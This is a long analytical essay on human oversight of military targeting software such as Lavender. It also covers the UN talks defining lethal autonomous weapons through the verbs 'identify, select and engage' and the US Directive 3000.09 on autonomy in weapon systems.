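Some officers also trusted the machine more than they trusted their colleagues. B. said he had more confidence in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger can distort judgement, as fear probably did aboard the Vincennes. But Lavender did not remove anger from the process, because people still chose the threshold and the number of civilians they were willing to kill.

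Software can also save time that people could spend on checking. Stanley said work he demonstrated in Maven used to take hours. If preparing a target file took three hours and now takes ten minutes, an analyst could spend another hour looking for reasons to reject it and still finish in less than half the time. Whether analysts do this depends on what commanders ask for. B. recalled constant demands to "bring us more targets", and RUSI concludes that the evidence from Gaza suggests speed took priority over accuracy. The IDF claimed in 2023 that Gospel had reduced civilian casualties, but the number of strikes alone cannot support that claim. Supporting it would require a comparison with similar strikes planned without the software.

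A program designed to find errors rather than targets could search each file for signs that a phone had changed hands, that two people shared a name, or that a suspect worked for the civil defence. If it caught half of the errors and a human reviewer independently caught half of the rest, a quarter would remain. But if it used the same location data and assumptions as Lavender, it would probably make the same mistakes.

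### What a substantive review would require

Suppose the software gives someone a rating of 87 largely because his phone once belonged to a militant. A reviewer who sees only his name, his rating and a recording of his voice can confirm that he is a man. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would need to see how heavily the rating depends on the phone, and then find out who was using it on the dates that made it suspicious. This requires access to the underlying intelligence, including any evidence against the software's conclusion.

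Like a Patriot supervisor with a veto, the reviewer also needs evidence the software did not use, such as a recent photograph, a report from a human source or the opinion of a second analyst who has not seen the rating. Reviewers could record their own opinion before they see the rating, which would be slower but would prevent the rating from becoming their starting point.

The reviewer then has to judge whether the person is a lawful target, because a rating cannot establish this. A person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and one of +972's sources asked whether someone who helps the group without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. Shortly before the strike, someone must also check whether the man is still in the building and who is with him. According to +972, aircraft sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because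 officers had not verified the information in real time.

Reviewers must be free to reject targets. An officer who is expected to approve dozens of targets a day, and whose superiors demand more, will find it hard to spend an hour on a doubtful one. Commanders could base the number of recommendations they release on the number of qualified reviewers. They could also stop using the software when its error rate rises, but measuring that rate requires fresh samples whenever someone changes the threshold or the training data.

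A military can test its reviewers by secretly adding 200 invented files on civilians to the queue and counting how many they reject. If they reject 20, they are catching about 10% of such errors. Ordinary records can also put an upper limit on the share of errors caught. If 10% of the flagged people are wrongly flagged and reviewers reject 2% of all files, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. Neither test would require a military to reveal its sources or its software, so a government that says its analysts examine every target independently could publish the rejection rate.

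## The UN talks: identify, select and engage as a legal definition

Anyone drafting rules on autonomous weapons has to decide whether an officer's approval of a machine's target, given after only a glance, is enough to exempt the weapon. Diplomats have discussed such questions in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and booby-traps. A Group of Governmental Experts drafts the text by consensus, so a single state can block it. In September 2026 the Group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems based on the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". States had used these verbs to mean different things, and each new wording changed which weapons the definition covered.

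### How the wording changed

The ICRC's first list of critical functions, in May 2014, had four steps: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In April 2015 it cut the list to selecting and attacking, and widened "select" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Sari notes that the ICRC was not always consistent. Four days after it presented the two-part definition, its closing statement listed identifying, selecting and attacking.

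Switzerland adopted the ICRC's broad meaning word for word, but Britain was more hesitant. In 2018 it argued that Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier, can detect a target using parameters that a controller sets, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On this view, states can automate detection with little concern, and a weapon that automates only detection is not autonomous.

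In 2019 the Group agreed its first conclusion on the subject, which listed autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of these weapons. This wording separated identification from selection and joined the functions with "or". Later papers used both "and" and "or". Draft articles that the United States, Britain and five other countries submitted in 2023 use "and" in the preamble but "or" in one of the articles. At a session in 2025, delegations that wanted "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although it reads "or".

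In August 2024 the Group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, began working from a single draft, known as the rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on.

| Rolling text | What the system can do | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | Might cover software that only helps people |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" | Drops the support clause; either of the first two functions is enough |
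| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" | Treats identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | Makes identifying a separate function again |
| June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | Leaves out attacks on specific targets that people have determined |

In den Bosch shortened the formula in May 2025 because a system normally has to identify a target before it can select one. Many delegations liked the shorter version because they thought it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared the short version would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

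The ICRC then proposed bringing back "identify", reversing its 2015 position. The proposal defined identifying a target as scanning the system's surroundings and matching a person or object against a predetermined target profile. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegations discussed the proposal's wording on the last day of the September 2025 session. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes the verb, but Sari points out that the definition was removed. This left the Group without an agreed meaning for the first part of its three-part test.

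The UN group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, 128 countries agreed. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", as quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The system must be able to do this without an operator intervening, and its way of engaging must cause loss of life. The June sentence used the same three verbs joined by "and", but did not include the wording about loss of life.

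### Five meanings of "identify"

Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the Group's records. The weakest is detection, where a sensor registers that something is there. Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar signals, has identified something in this sense as soon as it picks up a radar pulse, even one from a ferry.

Matching a profile goes further, because it places the object in a category. Harpy does this when it matches the pulse to an entry in its library of hostile radars. The ICRC proposed this meaning in 2025, and Sari considers it the dominant one now.

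A system can also confirm a preselected target by recognising the specific object that people have already chosen. The attack drone did this when its link failed and it kept tracking the truck its pilot had chosen. It had to work out whether a truck in the picture was that particular truck, whereas Harpy works out whether a signal comes from a hostile radar.

Some identification happens before anyone switches the weapon on. Analysts record the signals a type of radar emits and decide how closely a detected signal must match them. A person does this work, or is at least responsible for it, whatever the weapon does later.

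The last meaning of "identify" is legal classification, the judgement that something is a military objective. Several delegations apparently had this meaning in mind in March 2026, when they welcomed the return of "identify" because it strengthened the link with the rule of distinction. The word may strengthen that link less than they hoped, because a machine that compares shapes "identifies" its target in the dominant sense without judging whether it is a military objective.

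The definition joins its three functions with "and", so a weapon must perform all three to be covered, and whether it does depends on what "identify" means. The Harpy munition identifies its targets under two of the five meanings, detecting and matching. It does not under the other three, because people build the target profile and classify the target in law before launch, and on an ordinary search Harpy has no preselected target to confirm.

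In den Bosch tried to clarify this in a 2025 background paper by distinguishing identification before activation, identification after activation in a broad sense, and the mere recognition of an intended target. This helps with timing, but his second type ranges from matching a stored profile to deciding whether a newly found object is a lawful target, which are very different tasks.

Sari concludes that identification is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon, because people always do part of it. He reaches the same conclusion about selection in the narrow sense of choosing. When NATO's council approves a set of targets, it makes a choice that every later choice depends on. If he is right, no weapon performs all of either function, and a definition whose verbs were read literally would cover nothing. The drafters therefore had to explain which human contributions do not count.

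### Why "and" covers fewer systems than "or"

If either a machine or a person performs each of the three functions, there are eight possible arrangements. A definition with "or" covers seven of them, all except the one in which people do everything. The November 2024 formula, "identify and/or select, and engage", covers three, and "identify, select, and engage" covers one. The number of arrangements a definition covers does not indicate how many weapons it covers, because a single arrangement could include most of the world's guided missiles.

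It is harder to tell how many arrangements the May 2025 formula covers. If a machine "selects" a target only when it both identifies and chooses it, the formula covers one arrangement, as "identify, select, and engage" does. If either is enough, the formula covers three. The chair explained that "select" encompasses identification, but that does not settle which reading he meant.

Sari thinks the two extra arrangements in the November 2024 formula matter little. In one, the machine identifies and attacks but a person chooses, so the person has preselected the target. In the other, people do all the identifying and the machine chooses and attacks. He finds it difficult to see how this would work in practice, and says the machine would in effect be attacking targets that people had preselected.

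The second arrangement is easier to imagine than Sari suggests. Staff might confirm 20 missile launchers on a map and let a program select which to strike, in what order and when. Even if every launcher were a lawful target, nobody would have checked who was standing near each one when the program selected it. Sari may be right to exclude this arrangement from the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the arrangement would still need a rule.

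### What subparagraph 1A excludes

The December 2025 text added subparagraph 1A, which said that a system does not fall outside the definition just because a person "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Without this subparagraph, a manufacturer could argue that Harpy does not identify radars because people wrote its library.

Some delegations then worried that the definition had become too wide and would cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles. On 5 March 2026 the Group's draft gained a second sentence excluding systems when the people behind the attack choose the specific target. The June version widened this exclusion to apply when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

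A loose reading of "group of targets" could have defeated the rule, because a commander who sends a weapon after "the enemy's tanks" has in some sense determined a group. Delegations asked about this, and a few hours before the Group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out how he understood the equivalent sentences of paragraph 25. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, giving the example of a particular formation they had identified. If they specify only a category and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the system remains covered. No delegation objected before he suspended the meeting, but an oral statement is a weaker safeguard than words in the report would have been.

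The distinction between a group and a category is clear on paper, but a weapon may be unable to apply it, because the exclusion depends on which targets the commander had in mind. Suppose a drone crew watches 12 tanks drive into a valley, and the commander sends a weapon against those 12. If three more tanks arrive after launch, they belong to the category but not to the group. A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape cannot distinguish the three from the original 12. If it picks one of the 15 at random, it has a 20% chance of hitting a tank that nobody had determined as a target.

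It also has an awkward consequence for the convoy described in the section on attack drones. If the pilot identifies the convoy as a formation and the software picks the truck, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even though one of the trucks might belong to a farmer and nobody had checked it. The duty to verify each truck would remain, but any extra safeguards that states attach to autonomous weapons would not apply.

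The Group excludes mines for another reason, having left them to the CCW's existing protocol on mines and booby-traps. Sari adds that a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets. The ICRC's definition does include mines, so the two definitions cover slightly different sets of weapons.

### Four systems under three formulas

The table applies three of the formulas to systems from earlier sections. The 2019 conclusion listed essential characteristics but did not give a complete definition, so its column shows which systems its wording would cover if states used it as a definition.

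| System | 2019: identification, selection *or* engagement | May 2025: select (including identify) *and* engage | September 2026: identify, select *and* engage, with loss of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Covered | Covered, unless one accepts Britain's 2018 argument | Probably covered |
| Harpy searching an area | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Drone locked on a marked truck | Covered on a literal reading | Not covered | Not covered; disputed if the drone can also search |
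| Software that recommends targets | Probably not covered, although it identifies | Not covered | Not covered, unless it directs a weapon without approval |

Britain argued that the Phalanx gun only applies parameters that people have set. The same is true of Harpy and every other weapon that works from a stored profile, so the argument would remove nearly everything from the definition and is not much use for deciding which weapons it should cover. The first sentence of subparagraph 1A also rules it out.

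The final wording raises a different doubt about Phalanx, which mostly shoots at missiles with nobody on board. In den Bosch's statement still makes it likely that the definition covers Phalanx. He said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, including how it engages, and that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Phalanx can fire at aircraft and boats with people in them. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes the definition far too broad, since debris from almost any destroyed object can fall on someone. They are probably right that "loss of life" excludes very little. A crew might also argue that four missiles on its radar are a specific group that it has determined, in which case the definition would stop covering the gun just as it opened fire.

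**Harpy** is the clearest case, because the crew choose a category of target and the munition finds the individual targets. But if scouts have located an air-defence unit's six radars and the crew launch six Harpies at that unit, the crew could say that they determined the group, even though the munition and its software are the same as in any other launch.

The result for the **marked truck** depends on what "engage" means. If it means carrying out the attack, the formula with "or" covers the case, because software steers the drone for the last 10 seconds. If it means deciding to attack, the formula does not cover the case, because the pilot made that decision. The two later formulas do not cover it under either meaning, because they also require the machine to select the target, and the pilot did that.

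A drone that can do both jobs is harder to classify. Suppose its software can search an area by itself, but on this flight the pilot marked a truck. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability suggests that the definition covers the drone whatever the pilot did, but the sentence on specific targets suggests that it does not. He asked delegations to read the provisions together, which doesn't settle which one prevails. If capability always prevailed, the exclusion would apply only to weapons that cannot select targets at all, which the definition already leaves out. Applying the exclusion attack by attack seems more natural, but an investigator would then have to know which mode the pilot used, and an attack drone usually destroys that evidence.

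Recommendation software such as Lavender identifies targets, which would be enough under "or", but the 2019 conclusion was about weapons, and software that applies no force is not a weapon. The August 2024 text had a clause on supporting these tasks that might have covered such software, but the clause lasted only ten weeks. The remaining doubt concerns connections between systems. The rolling texts since November 2024 describe a combination of weapons and technological components, and Sari observes that any of the components may perform the critical functions. If software like Lavender sent coordinates directly to a drone that struck without human approval, the two together would be an autonomous weapon, but not if an officer had to approve the strike first.

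### The case for a broad definition and for a narrow one

The best argument for a broad definition is that makers can evade a narrow one. If the rules cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, a maker can escape them by adding a button for a person to select the target, even if that person does it poorly. The officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was intervening, because the words "without intervention by a human being" set no standard for the intervention. If the definition said "or" instead of "and", a system with the button would still be covered, because the machine would still identify the target and carry out the attack.

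Supporters can also point out that a definition bans nothing by itself. States could include Phalanx and then impose light duties on it, or none beyond those it already meets. Leaving a system out is riskier because it exempts the system from every rule, including future ones.

However, a definition that uses "or" would cover many weapons that few people would call autonomous, such as a heat-seeking missile that steers itself to an aircraft a pilot has picked. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and some delegations fear that a broad definition would lead to a ban on weapons they already use lawfully. Sailors could die if their ship lost its automatic defences. States with large arsenals would also have strong reasons to resist. Because the forum works by consensus, they could block the text or insist on rules too weak to do much to restrain the weapons that cause most concern.

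A broad definition is easier to defend if states can set different rules for different weapons than if every weapon it covers is banned. The Group had to choose a definition without knowing which would follow, because its mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". A cautious government therefore had reason to assume a ban and seek a definition that excluded its own weapons.

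A definition can also be too narrow. In 2017 the British defence ministry defined autonomous systems as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry, which has since softened the definition, designed it to make that statement possible. Such a definition would have let a government endorse almost any rule on autonomous weapons without restricting its own weapons.

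### Two alternatives to the three verbs

Sari would go back to "select and engage", with "select" in its wide sense. He argues that some work fits none of the three verbs. Checking the quality of intelligence, for example, neither identifies nor chooses a target, although a bad check can put the wrong building on a list. With one wide term, nobody has to decide which verb covers such work. States could then ask which parts of selection people perform before they activate the weapon and which they leave to it.

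This is a better question than whether to write "and" or "or". Sari also claims that the wide sense of "select" deals with nominal approval, but the argument is incomplete. If a weapon must perform all of selection after activation, a brief look by an officer still takes it out of the definition. If part of selection is enough, the definition may again include homing missiles, because they also do some identification. Someone still has to decide how much delegation counts, because the wide sense of "select" does not specify it. Sari wrote before the final report, in which the Group kept the three verbs.

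Lundgren and Wood doubt that any single definition is adequate. The usual one, which the US government and the ICRC broadly share, is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human input once activated. Taken literally, they say, this includes a combat dog and might include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. It also excludes an autonomous weapon that is temporarily broken, because it cannot do anything at that moment.

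Their base definition fixes some of these problems. It covers machine-based weapon systems that, when working properly and activated by someone, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They add modules to this definition as the purpose requires. One module gives the level of autonomy, and another names the functions it applies to, for which they suggest the steps of F2T2EA. Others record whether the weapon is designed to kill, whether it targets people or objects, whether it moves, and whether it works in a swarm.

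Described by mobility, target type and autonomy in each function, Harpy would be a mobile weapon against objects, with high autonomy in finding, fixing and engaging them. Phalanx would be a ship-mounted weapon against objects, with high autonomy from detection to assessment. Labelling both weapons "covered" hides these differences. Describing each function separately also makes it harder to call a whole vehicle autonomous when only one of its functions is.

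The module for functions should narrow the definition but can instead widen it, because the functions named in the template replace "identify, select and engage". If someone fills in only "track", the result covers a weapon that follows a target its operator chose, which the base definition leaves out. Negotiators would also need to agree on which modules each rule uses, and that could take as long as the debate over verbs has taken. Still, a treaty can describe a broad class of weapons and then single out parts of it for stricter treatment, rather than rely on one definition.

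### The limits that the ICRC proposes

The ICRC's own proposal would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, where the user cannot adequately foresee what the weapon will strike. One example might be a munition that keeps changing its target profiles after launch. The second covers weapons that directly target people. A drone that searches a field for soldiers would be prohibited, however accurate its software.

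For everything else, the ICRC wants the limits described in the section on Harpy: targets that are military by nature, a restricted area and duration, and a way to switch the weapon off. Most uses of Phalanx would probably meet these limits, because it fires at missiles, for short periods, with a crew beside it. Harpy attacks a permitted kind of target, but its crew would need to restrict the area and duration of its search. A drone searching for any truck would not meet the limits, because trucks are not military by nature.

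Under these proposals, an owner who already uses a weapon carefully would lose little if the definition included it. This removes much of the reason for a narrow definition. Lavender and Maven would still fall outside the definition because they apply no force, however much they contribute to the choice of target. Not every state would accept the ban on targeting people. Its supporters have to explain why a machine may destroy a crewed radar, and kill the crew, but may not aim at the crew. Their usual practical answer is that a machine can recognise a radar far more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender.

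### Human control in the final report

The Group's report does not go as far. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Robert in den Bosch's summary of it. According to that summary, the report affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with that law, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other provisions cover responsibility and accountability.

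The requirement to understand a weapon's effects resembles the ICRC's objection to unpredictable weapons, but in den Bosch presented it as a foundation for reducing risk, not as a ban. He described human control by its purpose, complying with the law, and did not mention requiring a person to approve each attack.

States joined the consensus with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. In its view, "must" in the report only restates a state's existing obligations. It also said that one provision on control does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a crew could meet the report's requirements for control by setting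 Harpy's library and search area and launching it.

Russia also supported human control, but wanted each state to decide its form and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. It complained that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. There is agreement on the words "control and human judgement", but a commander could not tell from them how much of either is enough.

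### The two-year mandate

The Group asked the CCW's Review Conference, which met in November 2026, to endorse the elements in its report and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. Many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for such a treaty, had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions left open by the last one.

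The conference agreed on a compromise. According to Anews, a group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

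The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It pointed to a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. The General Assembly can act by majority, so a handful of states cannot block the rest there as they can in the CCW. But a treaty that the main military powers had not joined would not bind the forces most likely to use these weapons.

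Governments may argue about the three verbs again in the next two years. Turkey's statement describes paragraph 25 as without prejudice to future understandings. A government that accepted a broad description when it had no practical consequences may read the same wording more narrowly once it determines which of that government's weapons a protocol would restrict.

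## Two United States rules: Directive 3000.09 and human control of nuclear launch

A government can make rules for its own forces without waiting for the UN talks to finish. The United States has had Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons since 2012, and it has a separate policy on nuclear weapons. The directive allows a weapon to attack without anyone approving that particular attack. The nuclear policy is much stricter and requires a person for the launch and for critical steps in informing the president.

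### What the directive covers

The current version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. This is roughly what others call a human on the loop.

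A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and determine when to fire, but the operator must keep control over which targets the weapon will engage. The directive also defines a specific group in writing, which the UN negotiators left to an oral statement. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not a model of tank.

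Some homing missiles that pick up their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous. Suppose a crew fires one at a warship ten minutes' flight away. At 15 metres per second, the warship can travel 9 km in that time, so the missile may have to search that far in every direction from the ship's position at launch. If a freighter is inside that area, the missile might home in on it instead. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew rely on tactics meant to make this as unlikely as possible, so the classification depends partly on how people use the missile.

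The table shows how the directive would apply to systems from earlier sections if US forces wanted to develop or field them. Senior review means approval by top Pentagon officials.

| System | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not required |
| Harpy searching for radars | Autonomous | Required |
| Drone that can only follow a truck its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
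| Drone that can also search for trucks by itself | Autonomous in one of its modes | Required |
| Bomb that a crew guide with a laser | Outside the directive | Not required |
| Maven | Outside the directive, since it is not a weapon | Not required |

Under the fourth row, a weapon with both kinds of mode needs the review, whichever mode its operator plans to use. The UN characterisation leaves this case open. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities. It binds only the Department of Defense, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, does not have to follow it.

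### Testing and senior review

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must undergo realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and retest the software after changes. The interface must clearly show operators what the weapon will do and what they must do themselves.

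The directive calls for reducing the risk of attacking the wrong target to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no numerical limit. A strict limit would take many tests to demonstrate. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake, far more than anyone is likely to fly with real munitions. Simulations can provide that many tests, but they cover only the decoys and weather that the programmers thought of.

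Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before US forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a legal review. If the algorithms or the kinds of target later change substantially, the weapon must pass both reviews again.

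Four groups of weapons escape this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers

The second and third exemptions apply only when the weapon selects equipment as its target, not people.

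The second exemption makes sense because a ship's crew may have very little time to respond. But it probably also covers Patriot in its automatic mode, and the 2003 shootdowns showed that a purely defensive weapon can still need careful scrutiny. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests, but testing helps little if nobody tells the crews the results, as happened with Patriot.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it would last.

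### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The directive's central sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without further input, and it sets out how to get them approved. The central sentence therefore cannot mean that a person must approve every strike, although readers often take it that way. Reviewers have to check that people can exercise judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes", which include everything up to activation.

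Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). He later co-wrote one of the experimental studies of automation bias.

Pentagon statements can sound stricter than the directive. In June 2026 an official said that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes both this statement and a revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and the possibility that the speed of future war may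 require completely autonomous ones. The two do not strictly conflict, because the statement is about present practice and the doctrine is about a possible future. But the statement is true of Phalanx only if the gun's software does not count as AI, and the directive would not stop the department from changing its practice.

### The 2026 revision and the dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not mention appropriate human judgement, so the Pentagon could keep, strengthen or drop that phrase and still comply.

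The deadline fell on 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since. At the end of the month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build such systems and supply them to the rest of the military, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported.

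Congress may write its own rule. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The bill was apparently unfinished in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits.

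Meanwhile, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a dispute over the same question between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Hegseth also sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

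The directive could not have settled this dispute, because it permits what Anthropic wanted to rule out. "Fully autonomous" is also not one of the directive's terms. If the phrase means any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, Anthropic's condition would cover Phalanx, a ship's last defence against missiles. If it means a weapon that nobody supervises, the condition would cover Harpy but not Phalanx. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

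Both sides had a serious argument. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets may know more about the model's failures than the buyer does, and a contract is one of its few ways to act on that knowledge. But a company that can restrict or withdraw software during a war gains power over military operations, and in a democracy that power belongs to elected leaders. Trump's memorandum follows the second argument. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, the Pentagon's technology chief repeats that Anthropic is a security risk. The department still uses models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk's Grok.

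### The case for judgement spread across the process

There is a good argument for the phrase "appropriate levels", even though it looks evasive. People exercise judgement over an attack when they design the weapon, plan the mission and authorise it, and a rule that covered only the last few seconds would leave out most of that judgement.

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how air forces choose targets, develops the point in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In her account, control over a strike is distributed among many people, and the person who releases the weapon may have little of it. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud never sees the target building. Few people would call that bomb uncontrolled, because the pilot relies on the analysts who identified the building, the specialist who measured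 its coordinates and the commander who approved the attack.

The same can be true of an autonomous weapon. Before a munition like Harpy is launched near a coast, an engineer might leave one radar type out of its library because a neutral neighbour uses the same model. A planner might limit the search to a 25 km circle. The commander might follow the legal adviser's recommendation to delay the launch until the evening ferry has docked, and allow a 40-minute search. Nobody would approve each dive, but these decisions would probably protect civilians better than an operator who approved each one but saw only a pattern of radio pulses.

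In a 2018 paper for the UN group, the United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A rule strict enough to restrain a drone used against trucks would leave a ship undefended. American officials also prefer "judgment" to "control" because a person can have complete control of a weapon and still judge badly, as when a pilot steers a drone by hand into the wrong truck.

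Ekelhof was describing how armed forces work, not defending the American directive. But when many people each make part of a decision, each may assume that somebody else has checked the rest. In the Tornado shootdown, the people who wrote Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles, the people who trained the crews and the crew who fired all exercised judgement, but their combined judgement did not amount to control over what the battery shot at.

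Sari's point about verification also applies to the coastal example, because nobody has looked at the particular radar the munition will hit. How much this matters depends on how well people know the area, and in empty desert it may hardly matter.

### The objection that "appropriate" sets no minimum

Critics object that nobody can violate a standard of appropriateness unless someone specifies what would be inappropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguity in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new version still did not explain the phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the directive, gives a diplomatic reason for keeping the wording. The phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so any change would have been very significant.

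The senior reviewers would probably approve a proposed munition that searches 10 square kilometres for 20 minutes for a distinctive military radar. They would probably reject one that searches 5,000 square kilometres for five hours for trucks, and could cite the risk to civilian trucks. But the directive sets no maximum area, duration or error rate, so other officials could approve the second munition without breaking any rule. Since the reviews are not normally public, outsiders could not easily check either decision.

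The directive sets stricter requirements for machines than for people. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for a weapon's autonomy. It sets no equivalent minimums for human judgement, such as what an operator must be able to see, how much time the operator must have, or how many planted errors a trained operator should catch. These minimums could vary by type of weapon. A rule might require no approval for a gun firing at missiles over open sea, but ten minutes with live video for a strike on a truck in a town. The American point that one level of human judgement does not fit every weapon is therefore a reason to have several minimums rather than none.

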